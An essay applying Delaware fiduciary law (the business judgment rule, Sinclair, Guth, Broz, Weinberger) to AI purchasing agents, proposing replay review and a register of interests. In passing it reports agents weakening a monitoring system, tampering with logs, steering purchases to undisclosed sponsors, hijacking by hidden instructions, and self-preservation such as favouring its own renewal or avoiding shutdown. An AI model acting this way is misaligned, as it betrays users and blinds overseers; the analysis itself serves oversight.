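Velasco's *Fiduciary Judgment Rules* (2021) discusses proposals to treat friends, parents and politicians as fiduciaries while easing the burden with a version of the business judgment rule. Velasco objects that the rule is a practical response to the peculiar needs of business, most of which are absent from friendship or parenthood. Deference in a new setting therefore needs its own justification. This applies even to an AI agent that buys supplies for a company, though its work is much closer to business than friendship is.

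Judges' limited knowledge of business is a familiar reason for deference. Cardamone dissented partly on this ground in *Athalie Doris Joy v. Nelson L. North*, reasoning that business judgments are intuitive, involve risk, and depend on shifting market conditions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because judges know little about surgery either, and doctors still face malpractice judgments. *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (Truth on the Market, 2011) points out that they do so even though everyone knows these judgments discourage people from practicing.

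The argument from expertise is weaker still for AI agents, because the reviewer doesn't have to be a judge. A company can ask its purchasing staff to look at purchases, run tests on code, or have a second model check the first one's work, though the second model may share the first one's biases. The argument becomes strong again when an agent is better at the task than any available reviewer, which already happens in some fields and will happen in more.

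Deferring to an expert also assumes that the expert is good at the particular task. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) argues that statistical systems do best on well-defined problems with plenty of data, and do poorly when the past is a weak guide. It cites research on hiring executives that left 70% of the variation in later performance unexplained. Models have become far more capable since then, but they still can't draw on data that nobody has. It seems reasonable to defer to an agent on tasks where it has a good record and to be more careful elsewhere.

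*Joy* also relies on the unfairness of judging directors in hindsight. Directors often have to decide quickly with incomplete information, and a reasonable gamble that failed may look foolish years later. A court cannot easily reconstruct what the directors knew or ignore how things turned out.

A reviewer can assess an AI agent's decision much better than a court can assess a board's, because the reviewer can rerun the decision. If the deployer has kept the model, the instructions and everything the agent read, the reviewer can run the agent again from the moment of decision, as often as necessary, without telling it what happened next. The reviewer can also change one fact at a time. In the case of the $450 purchase, if the agent reliably chooses the cheaper offer once the reviewer deletes the line about the partner from its instructions, then that line caused the overpayment.

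Replays have limits. The same model may answer differently each time, so one rerun proves little. Web pages change, companies retire models, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. An agent might also tamper with the records, and OpenAI has disclosed that its agents weakened a monitoring system. Still, these are mostly record-keeping problems, and a reviewer with good records has little reason to worry about hindsight bias.

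The reviewer can also look at a decision before the agent carries it out. In *Joy* the court had to review a committee's recommendation to drop a lawsuit, and the majority noted that hindsight posed no danger because the decision was still pending. The same is true of reviewing a purchase after an agent has filled a shopping cart but before it pays.

### Fear of liability

Directors usually own a small part of the company but could be held liable for an entire loss. Allen, then Delaware's chancellor, based his defense of the business judgment rule on this imbalance in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International* (1996). The plaintiff had founded a food company, lost his job there, and kept 13% of the stock. According to Quimbee's *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International, Inc*, he blamed the company's decline on a series of bad decisions, including the purchase of a factory with borrowed money. Allen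 answered that directors are not liable for losses from a decision made in good faith, unless there is evidence of self-dealing or an improper motive. He added that this protection benefits the stockholders.

Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $40 million. On average the company gains $30 million, so a director who owns 0.1% of the stock can expect to gain $30,000. But if there is even a 1% chance that a court would make her repay the loss after a failure, her expected liability is $200,000, and she is better off voting against a project that her stockholders would want.

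Some people doubt that this matters much in practice. *the myth of shareholders' economic interst* (2009), a blog post attacking Allen's opinion, argues that no social science has shown that liability for negligence would make managers too cautious, and that stockholders could fire the cautious ones. *Outside Director Liability*, a study from the years after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid out of their own pockets. Telman's *The Business Judgment Rule, Disclosure, and Executive Compensation* rejects all the usual justifications for the rule, partly because directors have so many other protections. The low number of payments doesn't settle the question, since the rule may be one reason it is so low. But with insurance and charter waivers in place, the rule probably does less to reassure directors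 than Allen's argument suggests.

An AI agent owns no stock and pays no damages. It won't turn down a worthwhile risk just because a reviewer may later criticize the result, so this reason for deference seems at first not to apply.

I think it is more accurate to say that the fear moves elsewhere.

A developer who penalizes an agent in training for every loss, without rewarding it equally for gains, will get a timid agent. Similarly, if the company behind the agent had to pay for every disappointing hotel, it would make the agent ask for confirmation at every step or refuse difficult tasks. Allen's argument therefore supports leniency toward honest mistakes, both in training agents and in imposing legal duties on companies, but it gives no reason to avoid reviewing what an agent did.

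### Who bears the loss

Investors can protect themselves against one company's bad decisions by owning stock in many companies. *Joy* treats this as a reason to let directors take risks, because larger gains at some companies will offset large losses at others. Truth on the Market adds that directors, whose careers depend on one company, are more cautious than such investors would like.

Diversification helps explain why the law tolerates failed gambles, but under Delaware law it does not change which interests directors must serve. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that directors should serve their stockholders as diversified investors with interests in the whole economy. Delaware courts instead start from the view that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company.

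Many people who use AI agents are not diversified. A family has one home and perhaps one retirement account, and a bad decision about either can do lasting damage. A large company whose agents make thousands of small purchases can absorb mistakes more easily, provided that the mistakes are independent.

Agents' errors often won't be independent, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases, each with a 1% chance of a $25 overpayment. The expected loss is $2,500. If the errors are independent, the actual loss will nearly always be between $1,500 and $3,500. If all the copies err together, there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $250,000. The payday loan tests, in which some models promoted a lender every time, look much closer to the second case.

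Using several suppliers' agents reduces this risk only if their models have different flaws. A flaw common to most leading models would hurt even those who use several, as a market crash hurts diversified investors. Some losses also fall on people who never chose the risk, such as strangers whose private emails an agent gives away. So the argument from diversification supports deference for small, independent decisions and counts against it for large or widely repeated ones.

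Repetition does help the reviewer in one way, because a modest random sample of an agent's decisions can reveal a pattern that no single decision would. Unlike a board, which sells its company once, an agent may make the same kind of choice thousands of times. Correcting the model or its instructions can then fix the problem in every copy.

### Markets, votes and the point of delegating

Besides suing directors, stockholders can sell their shares or vote for a new board, and a company that performs badly may attract a takeover. *Joy* also stresses that investors choose which companies to invest in, partly based on the quality of management, and so accept some risk of bad judgment.

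People also choose their AI agents, and can stop using one that is slow or keeps booking the wrong flights. They have no vote, but agents that are visibly incompetent should lose users to competitors. Competition does much less to prevent the $450 purchase, because it leaves the customer satisfied. Businesses that test agents before buying them may catch some purchases like this. For everyone else, market discipline is a better reason to tolerate errors than conflicts of interest, and Delaware law draws roughly the same line.

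Bainbridge (2004), in *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine*, defends the rule less on courts' weaknesses than on companies' need for someone with the authority to decide. Making directors more accountable inevitably takes away some of that authority, since a court that corrected every decision it disagreed with would in effect be running the company. Bainbridge concludes that courts should be reluctant to review decisions unless there is evidence of self-dealing.

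This argument applies to AI agents with little change. Someone who checks every flight, price and line of code has taken back the work they delegated. Worse, people asked to approve hundreds of actions a day will probably stop reading them, so their approvals will mean nothing. But the argument is strongest against review that interrupts the agent or replaces its choice with the reviewer's. A program that examines a sample of finished purchases overnight takes away almost none of the agent's authority.

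The right amount of review is partly an empirical question. *A Decision Theory Approach to the Business Judgment Rule* argues that courts lack the data to work out the ideal balance between a board's authority and accountability. Deployers of AI agents could collect such data by giving similar tasks to agents under different levels of review and comparing errors and costs.

### When directors rely on AI

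Legal scholars have written more about whether courts should still defer to human directors who base their decisions on AI than about whether AI agents themselves qualify for deference. In the situation they discuss, the directors claim the protection and the AI system only gives advice. Their debate is useful here mainly because it addresses how a decision-maker earns deference.

Delaware's § 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees, or experts chosen with reasonable care. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) argues that AI advice fits this rule poorly because the law expects directors to take responsibility for their decisions. German courts make this explicit by requiring directors to check that an expert's advice is plausible. A board can ask a human expert to explain a forecast, but if an opaque model predicts a successful stock offering, the board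 may not know whether the prediction rests on the company's credit rating or on the number of coffee shops near the stock exchange.

Current language models will answer a board's questions at length, so the lack of dialogue is less of a problem than it was. It is harder to know whether the answers are true. The models that recommended sponsored flights usually didn't mention the sponsorship, and a board that asked such a model for its reasons might hear only the ones that sound legitimate.

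Langenbucher argues that the scrutiny of a board's use of AI should depend on how far the decision is a business judgment and how much of it the board has handed over. A board that decides to pursue a new product idea from an AI system clearly owns the decision. It is less clear that a board owns its choice of a new member if it just accepts the system's candidate despite its own misgivings.

Helleringer and Möslein expect that, as AI tools become cheaper and more accurate, directors may eventually need to use them to count as properly informed. A board could then lose the business judgment rule's protection by ignoring AI as well as by trusting it blindly. They do not think directors must exhaust every source, since gathering information has costs, and they leave room for intuition where data are scarce.

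Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act Age*, set the strictest condition, arguing that deference is justified only where AI tools inform human judgment and do not replace it. Otherwise the rule would protect abdication, which *Aronson* already excludes. They would look for signs of real engagement, such as records of the board's deliberations and procedures for escalating strange outputs. They also warn that keeping such records can become a ritual that replaces actual deliberation.

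Taken literally, that condition would rule out deference to any agent that acts alone, since no human judgment is involved. But the business judgment rule protects directors from liability and usually ends the lawsuit. A principal who decides not to check each of an agent's purchases gives up much less. She hasn't excused anyone from liability, and if she later hears about a deal with the seller, she can still examine every past purchase.

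## How a conflict of interest is identified

Delaware courts stop deferring to directors who have a conflict of interest, so it matters what counts as one. The classic answer comes from *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), a Delaware Supreme Court case between an oil company and the minority stockholders of its Venezuelan subsidiary.

### The same board under two standards

Sinclair owned about 97% of the subsidiary, Sinven, and chose all its directors, nearly all of whom worked for companies in the Sinclair group. Francis Levien owned about 3,000 of the 120,000 publicly held shares. He complained that Sinven had paid out $108 million in dividends from 1960 to 1966, $38 million more than it earned, because Sinclair needed cash. He also complained that Sinclair had developed oil fields in Alaska, Canada, Paraguay and elsewhere without giving Sinven a part in them, and that another Sinclair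 subsidiary had broken a contract to buy Sinven's oil.

The trial court made Sinclair prove that all of this was fair, because Sinclair controlled Sinven and therefore owed it a fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court held that Sinclair had to prove fairness only where it had also engaged in self-dealing, meaning that it had used its control to get something from Sinven "to the exclusion of, and detriment to," the minority stockholders.

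By that definition the dividends were not self-dealing, because every share received the same amount, including Levien's, which would have brought him roughly $81,000. Sinclair's need for cash made no difference, since the court considered motives immaterial unless the dividends amounted to waste. A dividend would have been self-dealing if Sinven had had two classes of stock, one owned by Sinclair and one by the public, and had paid it only on Sinclair's. The court also deferred to Sinclair on the foreign oil fields, because Levien could not point to any opportunity that had come to Sinven and that Sinclair had taken.

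Levien won on the contract claim. Sinclair's wholly owned trading company had agreed to buy a minimum quantity of oil from Sinven and to pay on receipt, but it paid up to 30 days late and bought less than the minimum. Because Sinclair got the oil and the public stockholders had no share in it, Sinclair had to prove that it was fair for Sinven not to enforce the contract. Sinclair argued that it had bought everything Sinven produced, but it could not prove that Sinven had been unable to produce or obtain more.

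Sinven's directors were no more independent when they declared the dividends than when they failed to enforce the contract. The court treated the two decisions differently because of who benefited from each.

The obvious weakness of this test is that stockholders may not value equal payments equally. A parent company short of cash wants dividends now, while a small stockholder might prefer that the subsidiary drill more wells. H2O's *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien*, a set of questions for law students, raises the possibility that the court's definition condones abuse of minority stockholders. The law professor Bob Thompson, quoted in *Delaware Supreme Court's 1971 Opinion in Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (2008), wrote that the decision left majority stockholders room for "selfish" ownership, but that other doctrines have since developed to constrain them.

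Still, AI agents need some such test, because the company behind an agent gains from nearly everything the agent does. If an agent books a hotel after one search instead of ten, the company saves on computing and the user gets an answer sooner. Treating every such gain as a conflict would mean reviewing nearly everything the agent does. But under such a test, a user who would rather have waited for ten searches is in the same position as the stockholder who wanted more wells.

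The requirement of a detriment is harder to apply. In the $450 purchase, the company's deal with the seller is a benefit the user does not share, and the $25 overpayment is the detriment. But a reviewer may be able to find out about the deal and not about the cheaper offer. That reviewer needs a test that doesn't require a detriment.

### Opportunities that belong to the principal

Delaware has had such a test since its Supreme Court decided *Guth v. Loft, Inc.* in 1939. Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of candy stores with soda fountains, and had picked its directors. In 1931 he decided to replace Coca-Cola in the stores because Coca-Cola refused Loft a discount on syrup. At almost the same time, the company that made Pepsi-Cola went bankrupt, and Megargel, the man behind it, offered Guth a chance to acquire the formula and trademark. Guth took the deal for himself. He built up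 Pepsi with Loft's money, factory and staff, sold the syrup to Loft, and ended up, together with a company called Grace, owning 91% of Pepsi's stock.

Guth argued that Loft was a local retailer with no interest in a national wholesale business. The court found that Loft already made all its own syrups except cola, had wholesale sales of more than $800,000 a year, and urgently needed a new cola because Guth himself had decided to drop the old one. It held that officers and directors may not take an opportunity for themselves if:

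- the company can afford it;
- it is in the company's line of business;
- the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it; and
- taking it would bring their own interests into conflict with the company's.

Directors and officers may take a business opportunity for themselves if it came to them as individuals, it is not essential to the company, the company has no interest or expectation in it, and they have not wrongly used the company's resources to pursue it.

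Loft did not have to prove that it had lost money. The court explained that the rule exists to remove temptation by taking away the profit, whether or not the company suffered. Guth's position was itself the problem, and the court said he "made himself the judge in his own cause." He set the price of the syrup as head of Pepsi and could accept it as head of Loft.

The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc* (1996) showed how a director can legitimately keep an opportunity. Robert Broz was a director of CIS, a cellular telephone company, and the sole owner of a competitor. In 1994 a broker offered him a license to provide service in part of northern Michigan, next to an area his company already served. The broker had not offered it to CIS, which had just emerged from bankruptcy and could not have bought it without its creditors' approval. CIS's chief executive told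 Broz the company wasn't interested, but Broz never formally presented the offer to the board.

Meanwhile, PriCellular, which was trying to take over CIS, also wanted the license and obtained an option to buy it for $6.7 million. The seller could still accept another offer if it was at least $500,000 higher. Broz offered $7.2 million and got the license. Nine days later PriCellular completed the takeover, and CIS, under its new owner, sued him.

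The trial court ruled against Broz, but the Supreme Court reversed. Offering an opportunity to the board protects a director from liability, but failing to do so is not automatically a breach. CIS could not afford the license and did not want it, and Broz had heard about it independently. He also did not have to consider the plans of PriCellular, which had not yet bought CIS and was struggling to finance the purchase. The court stressed that none of the factors from *Guth* is decisive on its own.

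The conflict was easier to identify in a 2019 case. According to Morris James' *Chancery Applies the Corporate Opportunity Doctrine and Finds Duty of Loyalty Breach*, a director and executive of Personal Touch Holding bought a building that he knew the company wanted for its operations. *Chancery Finds Usurpation of Corporate Opportunity* (2019) adds that he bought it secretly and then offered to lease it to the company at what the court found to be an above-market rent.

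AI agents that search for bargains will create similar disputes. Suppose an agent looking for used machinery for a small manufacturer finds a lathe worth $14,000 on sale for $8,000. The company behind the agent could buy the lathe and resell it, or steer it to a customer who pays for a more expensive plan. The manufacturer has a strong claim under *Guth*, because it wanted a lathe, could pay for one, and had the agent working for it. Broz's defense doesn't seem available to the agent, since an agent working on a customer's task has no private capacity in which to receive an offer. The company might have found the lathe some other way, but it could prove this only if it kept each customer's searches separate.

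If two customers of the same company both want the lathe, *Guth* doesn't settle who should get it. *Broz* helps a little, because CIS knew from the beginning that Broz owned a competitor. A company whose agents serve competing customers could at least tell those customers so at the start.

H2O's *Guth v. Loft* distinguishes Guth's use of Loft's resources from his taking of the opportunity. The use of resources may be the more common problem with AI. Kolt worries that agents could use confidential information from users to create personalized marketing or to train new models that the users never asked for. The users would then be supplying resources for someone else's business, as Loft did when Guth used its money and factory.

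### Delaware's definitions

Courts worked out these tests case by case. In 2025 Delaware's legislature put definitions into the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, in § 144(e).

A **material interest** is an actual or potential benefit, including the avoidance of a detriment, that does not go to the company or to its stockholders generally. For a director, the benefit must also be one that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment." For anyone else, it only has to be material to that person.

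For a director, a **material relationship** is a family, financial, professional, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

A **disinterested director** is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does.

A **controlling stockholder** is someone who, together with affiliates and associates, has a majority of the voting power, the right to choose most of the board, or power equivalent to a majority holder's. That equivalent power must come from having both at least one third of the votes and managerial authority over the company. Several stockholders who agree to act together can count as a control group.

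The one-third floor makes the law more predictable, but it also means that a founder with 30% of the votes and no right to choose the board is not a controlling stockholder, even if everyone at the company does what he wants. Leo Fink, who owned 47% of the parking company in *Aronson*, would be above the floor, but a challenger would still have to show that his stake and his managerial authority gave him as much power as a majority holder has.

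None of these definitions requires proof of what the director was thinking. A director who would have voted the same way without a stake is still interested if the stake would reasonably be expected to affect someone in that position. The definition of a material interest doesn't require harm either, whereas self-dealing in *Sinclair* did. Whether the transaction was fair or independent people properly approved it is considered later.

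Looking for a stake first also makes sense for AI agents, but the standard of impaired objectivity needs some adjustment. A bigger stake generally tempts people more, which is why a trivial one doesn't count. But in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments, the size of the commission did not reliably predict the models' behavior, so a rule that ignored commissions below, say, $10 could miss much of the problem. A developer can, however, measure a stake's effect on an agent by replaying decisions with and without the commission, whereas a judge has to guess how a stake would affect a director.

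Delaware law also makes some conflicts hard to prove. If the board of a listed company determines that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, the law presumes that she is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. The fact that an interested person nominated her is not, by itself, evidence that she has a conflict.

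### Does software have interests?

The *Guth* court attributed the duty of loyalty to "a profound knowledge of human characteristics and motives." One could object that if software doesn't have human motives, a rule designed around them may not be appropriate for it.

Kolt reports that legal scholars once firmly rejected the idea of a self-interested machine. Margaret Radin wrote in 2000 that computers do not embezzle, and that only in science fiction would one leave its assigned work to pursue its own ends. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that a bot is not a utility maximizer. Kolt is more cautious, noting that these remarks are decades older than today's agents and that an agent with no interests of its own can still fail to serve its user. Kolt also thinks the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence, whereas with people it is usually motivation.

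The objection fails when the company behind the agent stands to gain, as the example of Sinven's directors shows. Levien didn't have to prove that any of them had personally profited from the broken contract, because they worked for Sinclair's companies and Sinclair benefited. An AI agent that follows its deployer's instructions is in much the same position. Even if Bellia and Radin are right about software, the $450 purchase would still involve a conflict, because the company that made the deal with the seller has ordinary financial interests.

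Unlike a director, who knows who employs her, an agent may know nothing about its company's deals, and its training may not favor them either. In that case the company's gain doesn't affect the agent's judgment. But confirming that a company earns a commission is much easier than ruling out every way it might have influenced its model. A reviewer can therefore reasonably treat the company's gain as enough to justify a closer look, and accept that some of these checks will be unnecessary.

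The agent's own stake is harder to identify, because it requires deciding what counts as a benefit to an agent. A director clearly benefits from money or from keeping her seat. But a spreadsheet gains nothing from running on a faster computer, and it isn't obvious that an AI agent does.

One answer is that something benefits an agent if it helps the agent achieve its goals, whether or not the agent has feelings about it. On this account, agents with very different goals would benefit from many of the same things. Suppose one agent's goal is to cut a company's spending and another's is to buy the best equipment at any price. Neither can achieve its goal if someone switches it off first, and more computing power and wider permissions would help both. Kolt cites a mathematical version of this argument, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), in which Turner and colleagues proved that in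 certain environments most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open, for example by avoiding shutdown.

This argument is limited because the theorem concerns perfect planners and counts all possible goals equally, whereas developers train imperfect agents toward particular goals. An agent that only has to book one flight gains little from still running next year. Even an agent that has a reason to do something may not do it.

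The Delaware standard requires only a reasonable expectation that a benefit would sway someone, not proof that it did. That expectation seems far-fetched for an agent that exists for ten minutes, but reasonable for one that runs for months and has a say in its own budget or replacement, especially since models have judged the same replacement differently depending on whether they were being replaced or were the replacement.

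*Sinclair* helps separate harmless benefits from worrying ones. Suppose an agent asks for $40 of extra computing to compare more suppliers and saves its principal $2,000. The agent gets more resources, but the principal shares in the gain, much as Levien shared in the dividends. Now suppose the agent recommends renewing its own $60,000 license when a competing agent would do the same work for $45,000. The agent would stay in operation, but the principal would pay $15,000 more and get nothing extra in return.

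It is also unclear what counts as the agent when identifying a conflict of interest. Its interests might extend to other copies of the same model, to the next version, or to anything with the same name. In Lehr and colleagues' tests, the favoritism depended on the name in the prompt, so a definition based only on which model is running would miss some of it.

Companies often pay people according to their results, and they could deliberately give AI agents a similar financial interest by letting them keep some of the money they save. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that programming AI to care about its own resources would artificially create "the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve."

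### A register of interests

Overseers can start checking for conflicts before they settle what agents want, by drawing up a register of interests. This is a list, made in advance, of the people, companies, products and resources whose gain would put the agent in conflict. Here is a draft for an agent that buys software, cloud computing and office supplies for a mid-sized company.

| Entry | What it lists | A purchase that would match |
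|---|---|---|
| The maker's products | Everything that the developer, the deployer and their affiliates sell | A cloud contract with the developer's parent company |
| Commissions | Every seller, marketplace or tool operator that pays the developer or deployer, and the rate | Printer paper from a supplier that pays the deployer 5% |
| Other copies | Products and agents that run on the same model, or share its name or maker | A customer service bot built on the agent's own model |
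| Computing resources | The agent's budget for computing, and the machines and helper agents it can use | A more expensive subscription for the agent itself |
| Permissions | The accounts, passwords and spending limits available to the agent | Payment software that would let the agent approve larger orders alone |
| Logs | The records and monitoring tools that show what the agent did | A cheaper logging service that deletes records after a week |
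| Evaluation | The tests, ratings and contract renewals that determine whether the company keeps the agent | A consultant's comparison of competing purchasing agents |

Before the agent pays for anything, an ordinary program would compare the seller, the product and the effects of the purchase with the register. A match would send the purchase to stricter review, because the agent's own assurance that it was sound would not be enough. The purchase might still be sound, since the developer's parent company may well offer the best cloud service.

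The entries on logs and evaluation are easy to overlook because the seller may have no connection with the agent's maker. Few companies would let a bookkeeper choose the auditor just to save money. An agent that chooses a logging service has a similar conflict, since a service that deletes records after a week might save the company $300 a month but would also leave less evidence of the agent's mistakes.

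The developer and deployer would have to supply most of the information about products and commissions, while the customer would know more about the agent's permissions, logs and contract renewal. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the register, because it could then decide which of its own purchases are scrutinized.

The four prohibitions that Kolt takes from agency law are useful for checking whether the list is complete. The first two rows deal with benefits from the principal's transactions. To cover the prohibition on supporting adverse parties, the list could add any seller for which the same deployer also runs a sales agent. To cover the prohibition on helping competitors, it could add rival buyers that use the deployer's agents. The draft also omits the principal's confidential information, so an eighth row could list everyone who receives the company's purchasing data, including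 the developer if it trains models on that data.

A register that traced every connection would be useless, because a large developer has investors, suppliers and partners throughout the economy, and almost every purchase would match. Delaware's definition of a disinterested director considers the director's relationships with anyone who has a material interest, but not that person's other acquaintances. The register could similarly list a supplier that pays the deployer, but not the supplier's own suppliers. For shareholdings, it could set a minimum, such as 10% ownership. That would be simple to check, though some investors might keep their stakes just below the minimum to avoid being listed.

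Delaware's presumption in favor of directors who pass the stock exchange's test would be a poor model for AI agents. A strong presumption that an agent has no conflict with sellers missing from its conflict list would give the developer or deployer a reason to leave sellers off.

### What the register would miss

A register can only list conflicts that somebody knows about and is willing to report, and the developer may not know what its training has taught the model. If training has made the agent favor the developer's products, those purchases will still match an entry, because the register lists the products regardless of why the agent chose them. But if the developer rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, the agent may drag out every purchase with needless questions. This benefits the developer, yet no entry in the register matches, because the sellers and products are unobjectionable.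 Finding this sort of problem requires information about the training, or experiments that compare the agent's behavior with other models'.

Undisclosed deals are a simpler problem but perhaps a worse one. The director of Personal Touch bought his building secretly and probably would not have entered the purchase in a register. A voluntary register may list mainly harmless deals, because companies most want to hide the ones that reviewers most need to see. Even an honest deployer may not know about commissions paid to the operators of outside tools, who rarely mark their ads as sponsored. A seller that takes control of the agent through hidden instructions may not have a deal with anyone.

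Some conflicts arise after the work has begun. When the broker first approached Broz, PriCellular had not yet made its offer for CIS, but by the time he bought the license, the company had almost completed the takeover. An AI agent's situation can change much faster. Halfway through a negotiation, a software vendor might offer free computing credits for the agent's own use, or the agent might come across an email about plans to replace it. A register checked only at the beginning would miss both. Checking it again before every payment would catch the credits if they appear in the vendor's offer. The email would be harder to catch because it changes what the agent knows but not how the purchase looks.

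If the register is updated often, a reviewer might judge an old purchase by a conflict that appeared later. The *Guth* court considered only the circumstances when the opportunity arose. To do the same, a reviewer would need a dated copy of every version of the register and a record of what the agent had read before it chose.

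## Testing a conflicted transaction for fairness

One option for a reviewer who finds a conflict of interest is to undo the transaction, whether or not it was fair. English judges settled on this rule for trustees, and American courts at first applied it to company directors too. Delaware courts now let a conflicted director or controlling stockholder keep the deal by proving that it was fair.

### The flat ban

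Lawyers usually trace the ban to *Keech v. Sandford*, an English case from 1726. A trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. Lord King still made him hand over the lease and the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person who couldn't have the lease. But he thought it was obvious what trustees would do if they could keep any lease that a landlord refused to renew for a beneficiary.

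The modern version is called the no-further-inquiry rule. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) explains that a beneficiary who shows that the trustee had a personal interest in a transaction can cancel it or claim the trustee's profit, even if the price was fair and the trust gained.

Langbein thinks the rule often hurts the people it should protect. In a New York case, *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946), the executors of an estate had to sell a commercial property to pay taxes, and an investor, Cohen, offered more than its appraised value. One executor, Ely, wanted to seek a higher price from the Woolworth store chain. The others agreed on condition that Ely buy the property himself at Cohen's price if neither Woolworth nor Cohen bought it. Neither did, so Ely had to buy it. Years later some of the beneficiaries asked the court to reverse the sale, presumably because the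 property had risen in value. The judge had no doubt that the price was fair and that the executors had acted in good faith, but he ruled for the beneficiaries because he feared that less honest executors would copy the arrangement. After that ruling, a sensible executor would take the first good offer instead of seeking a higher one.

Langbein argues that the rule made more sense when courts had no good way to find out what had happened. Around 1800, the English Court of Chancery relied on written questions, which lawyers had to draft before hearing any of the answers and could put to a witness only once. Nobody cross-examined witnesses in court. A trustee could hide a great deal under this system, so judges presumed that a conflicted trustee had acted wrongly. Courts today can demand documents and cross-examine witnesses, and professional trustees keep detailed records. Langbein would therefore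 keep the presumption but let the trustee rebut it by proving that the transaction was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

Leslie (2005), in *Trusting Trustees*, defends the ban on self-dealing by trustees. Beneficiaries are often children or people with little financial knowledge, who are unlikely to notice a bad deal and, unlike stockholders, cannot sell their interest and leave. The ban also gives trustees a clear rule against doing business with the trust. A trustee who thinks a particular deal would help can ask a court or the beneficiaries for permission first. Leslie also worries that the duty will lose moral force if trustees come to see self-dealing as something they may do when they can justify it, and that more of them will then try.

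One of Leslie's examples, *In re Anneke* (1949), resembles what might happen with AI agents. A trust company bought bonds slightly below face value and sold them to the trust at face value, through an affiliate with a different name. Its regular reports on the investments never made clear that it essentially owned the seller. The beneficiaries did not object until 1948, twenty-two years after the trust began. The trust document mentioned commissions for the company's bond department, but the Minnesota Supreme Court would not read this as permission for self-dealing, because such permission required "clear and unmistakable language."

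Users of AI agents have some of the same weaknesses as these beneficiaries. For example, few would recognize a company with an unfamiliar name as the developer's affiliate. But users can switch agents much more easily than a beneficiary can leave a trust, and an agent's log can record far more about a deal than a Chancery judge would have learned. Software can't feel shame, but Leslie's argument for a plain message still applies to AI because an ordinary program can enforce "never buy from the developer," while "buy from the developer only when the deal is fair" requires judgment.

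Lawmakers have already relaxed the ban for some human agents. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for the states quoted by JD Supra, says an agent who acts with care for the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits." Langbein notes that the people who hold such powers are usually spouses or children, who often stand to inherit whatever the principal doesn't spend. A strict ban would therefore rule out the people the principal trusts most. Leslie, by contrast, favors a strict ban even outside trusts. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, she would prefer to prohibit all self-dealing by nonprofit boards, though she concedes that most people oppose this.

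### What entire fairness tests

Corporate law also began with a ban, under which a company could cancel any contract with one of its directors. Langbein describes how corporate law abandoned this rule over the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Directors are often suppliers, lenders or customers, and a company may get better terms from them than from strangers. A board usually has other members who can judge the deal, whereas most American trusts have only one trustee. Stockholders in a public company can also sell their shares.

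H2O's *The Duty of Loyalty*, a chapter of an online casebook, illustrates the risk of this leniency with an example. Mikhail owns half of an oil company and all of a second company, and he makes the oil company sell oil to the second company at $10 a barrel when the market price is $16. The oil company loses $6 on each barrel, and its other stockholders bear $3 of that loss. The example is followed by a question for students about why the law permits any self-dealing at all.

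An AI agent, like a trustee, usually has no colleague to approve its deals, and users rarely leave over conflicts they can't see. So the main argument for letting an agent's conflicted deals stand has to be that they might benefit the user.

The standard account of what makes a deal fair comes from *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. The Signal Companies owned 50.5% of UOP and in 1978 bought out the other stockholders for $21 a share. Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, two Signal officers who also sat on UOP's board, had used UOP's information to study the purchase and concluded that it would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24. According to Quimbee's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*, Signal could expect a return of 15.7% at $21 and 15.5% at $24. Paying $24 would have barely changed Signal's return but given the minority stockholders another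 $17 million.

UOP's outside directors never saw the study, and neither did the minority stockholders, who voted for the merger. An investment bank had given UOP's board an opinion that $21 was fair, but had prepared it in a hurry. The trial court ruled for Signal, and the Supreme Court reversed.

The *Weinberger* court divided fairness into two parts. Fair dealing covers the timing of the transaction and how the parties initiated, structured, negotiated, disclosed and approved it. Fair price covers the economic terms, including anything that affects the value of what is exchanged. A court considers both parts together and reaches one verdict. H2O's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc* explains that the controlling stockholder must prove the deal was fair, although approval by independent directors or informed stockholders can shift that burden or sometimes end the review.

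Arledge and Chitiea's study showed that the buyer could comfortably pay $24 a share for UOP, but it did not prove that UOP was worth that much. Anyone bargaining for the seller would badly want to know what the buyer could pay. Withholding the study was therefore mainly a failure of fair dealing, and its effect on the price was harder to measure. When the case went back to the trial court, the minority stockholders got an extra $1 a share, rather than the $3 that would have brought them to $24.

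Laster (2024) argues in *The Distinctive Fiduciary Duties That Stockholder Controllers Owe* that entire fairness only requires a controlling stockholder not to do harm. The minority must receive at least the substantial equivalent of what they had before. Courts look for signs of genuine bargaining because bargaining makes a price that meets this standard more likely. The controlling stockholder doesn't have to believe that the deal is good for the minority.

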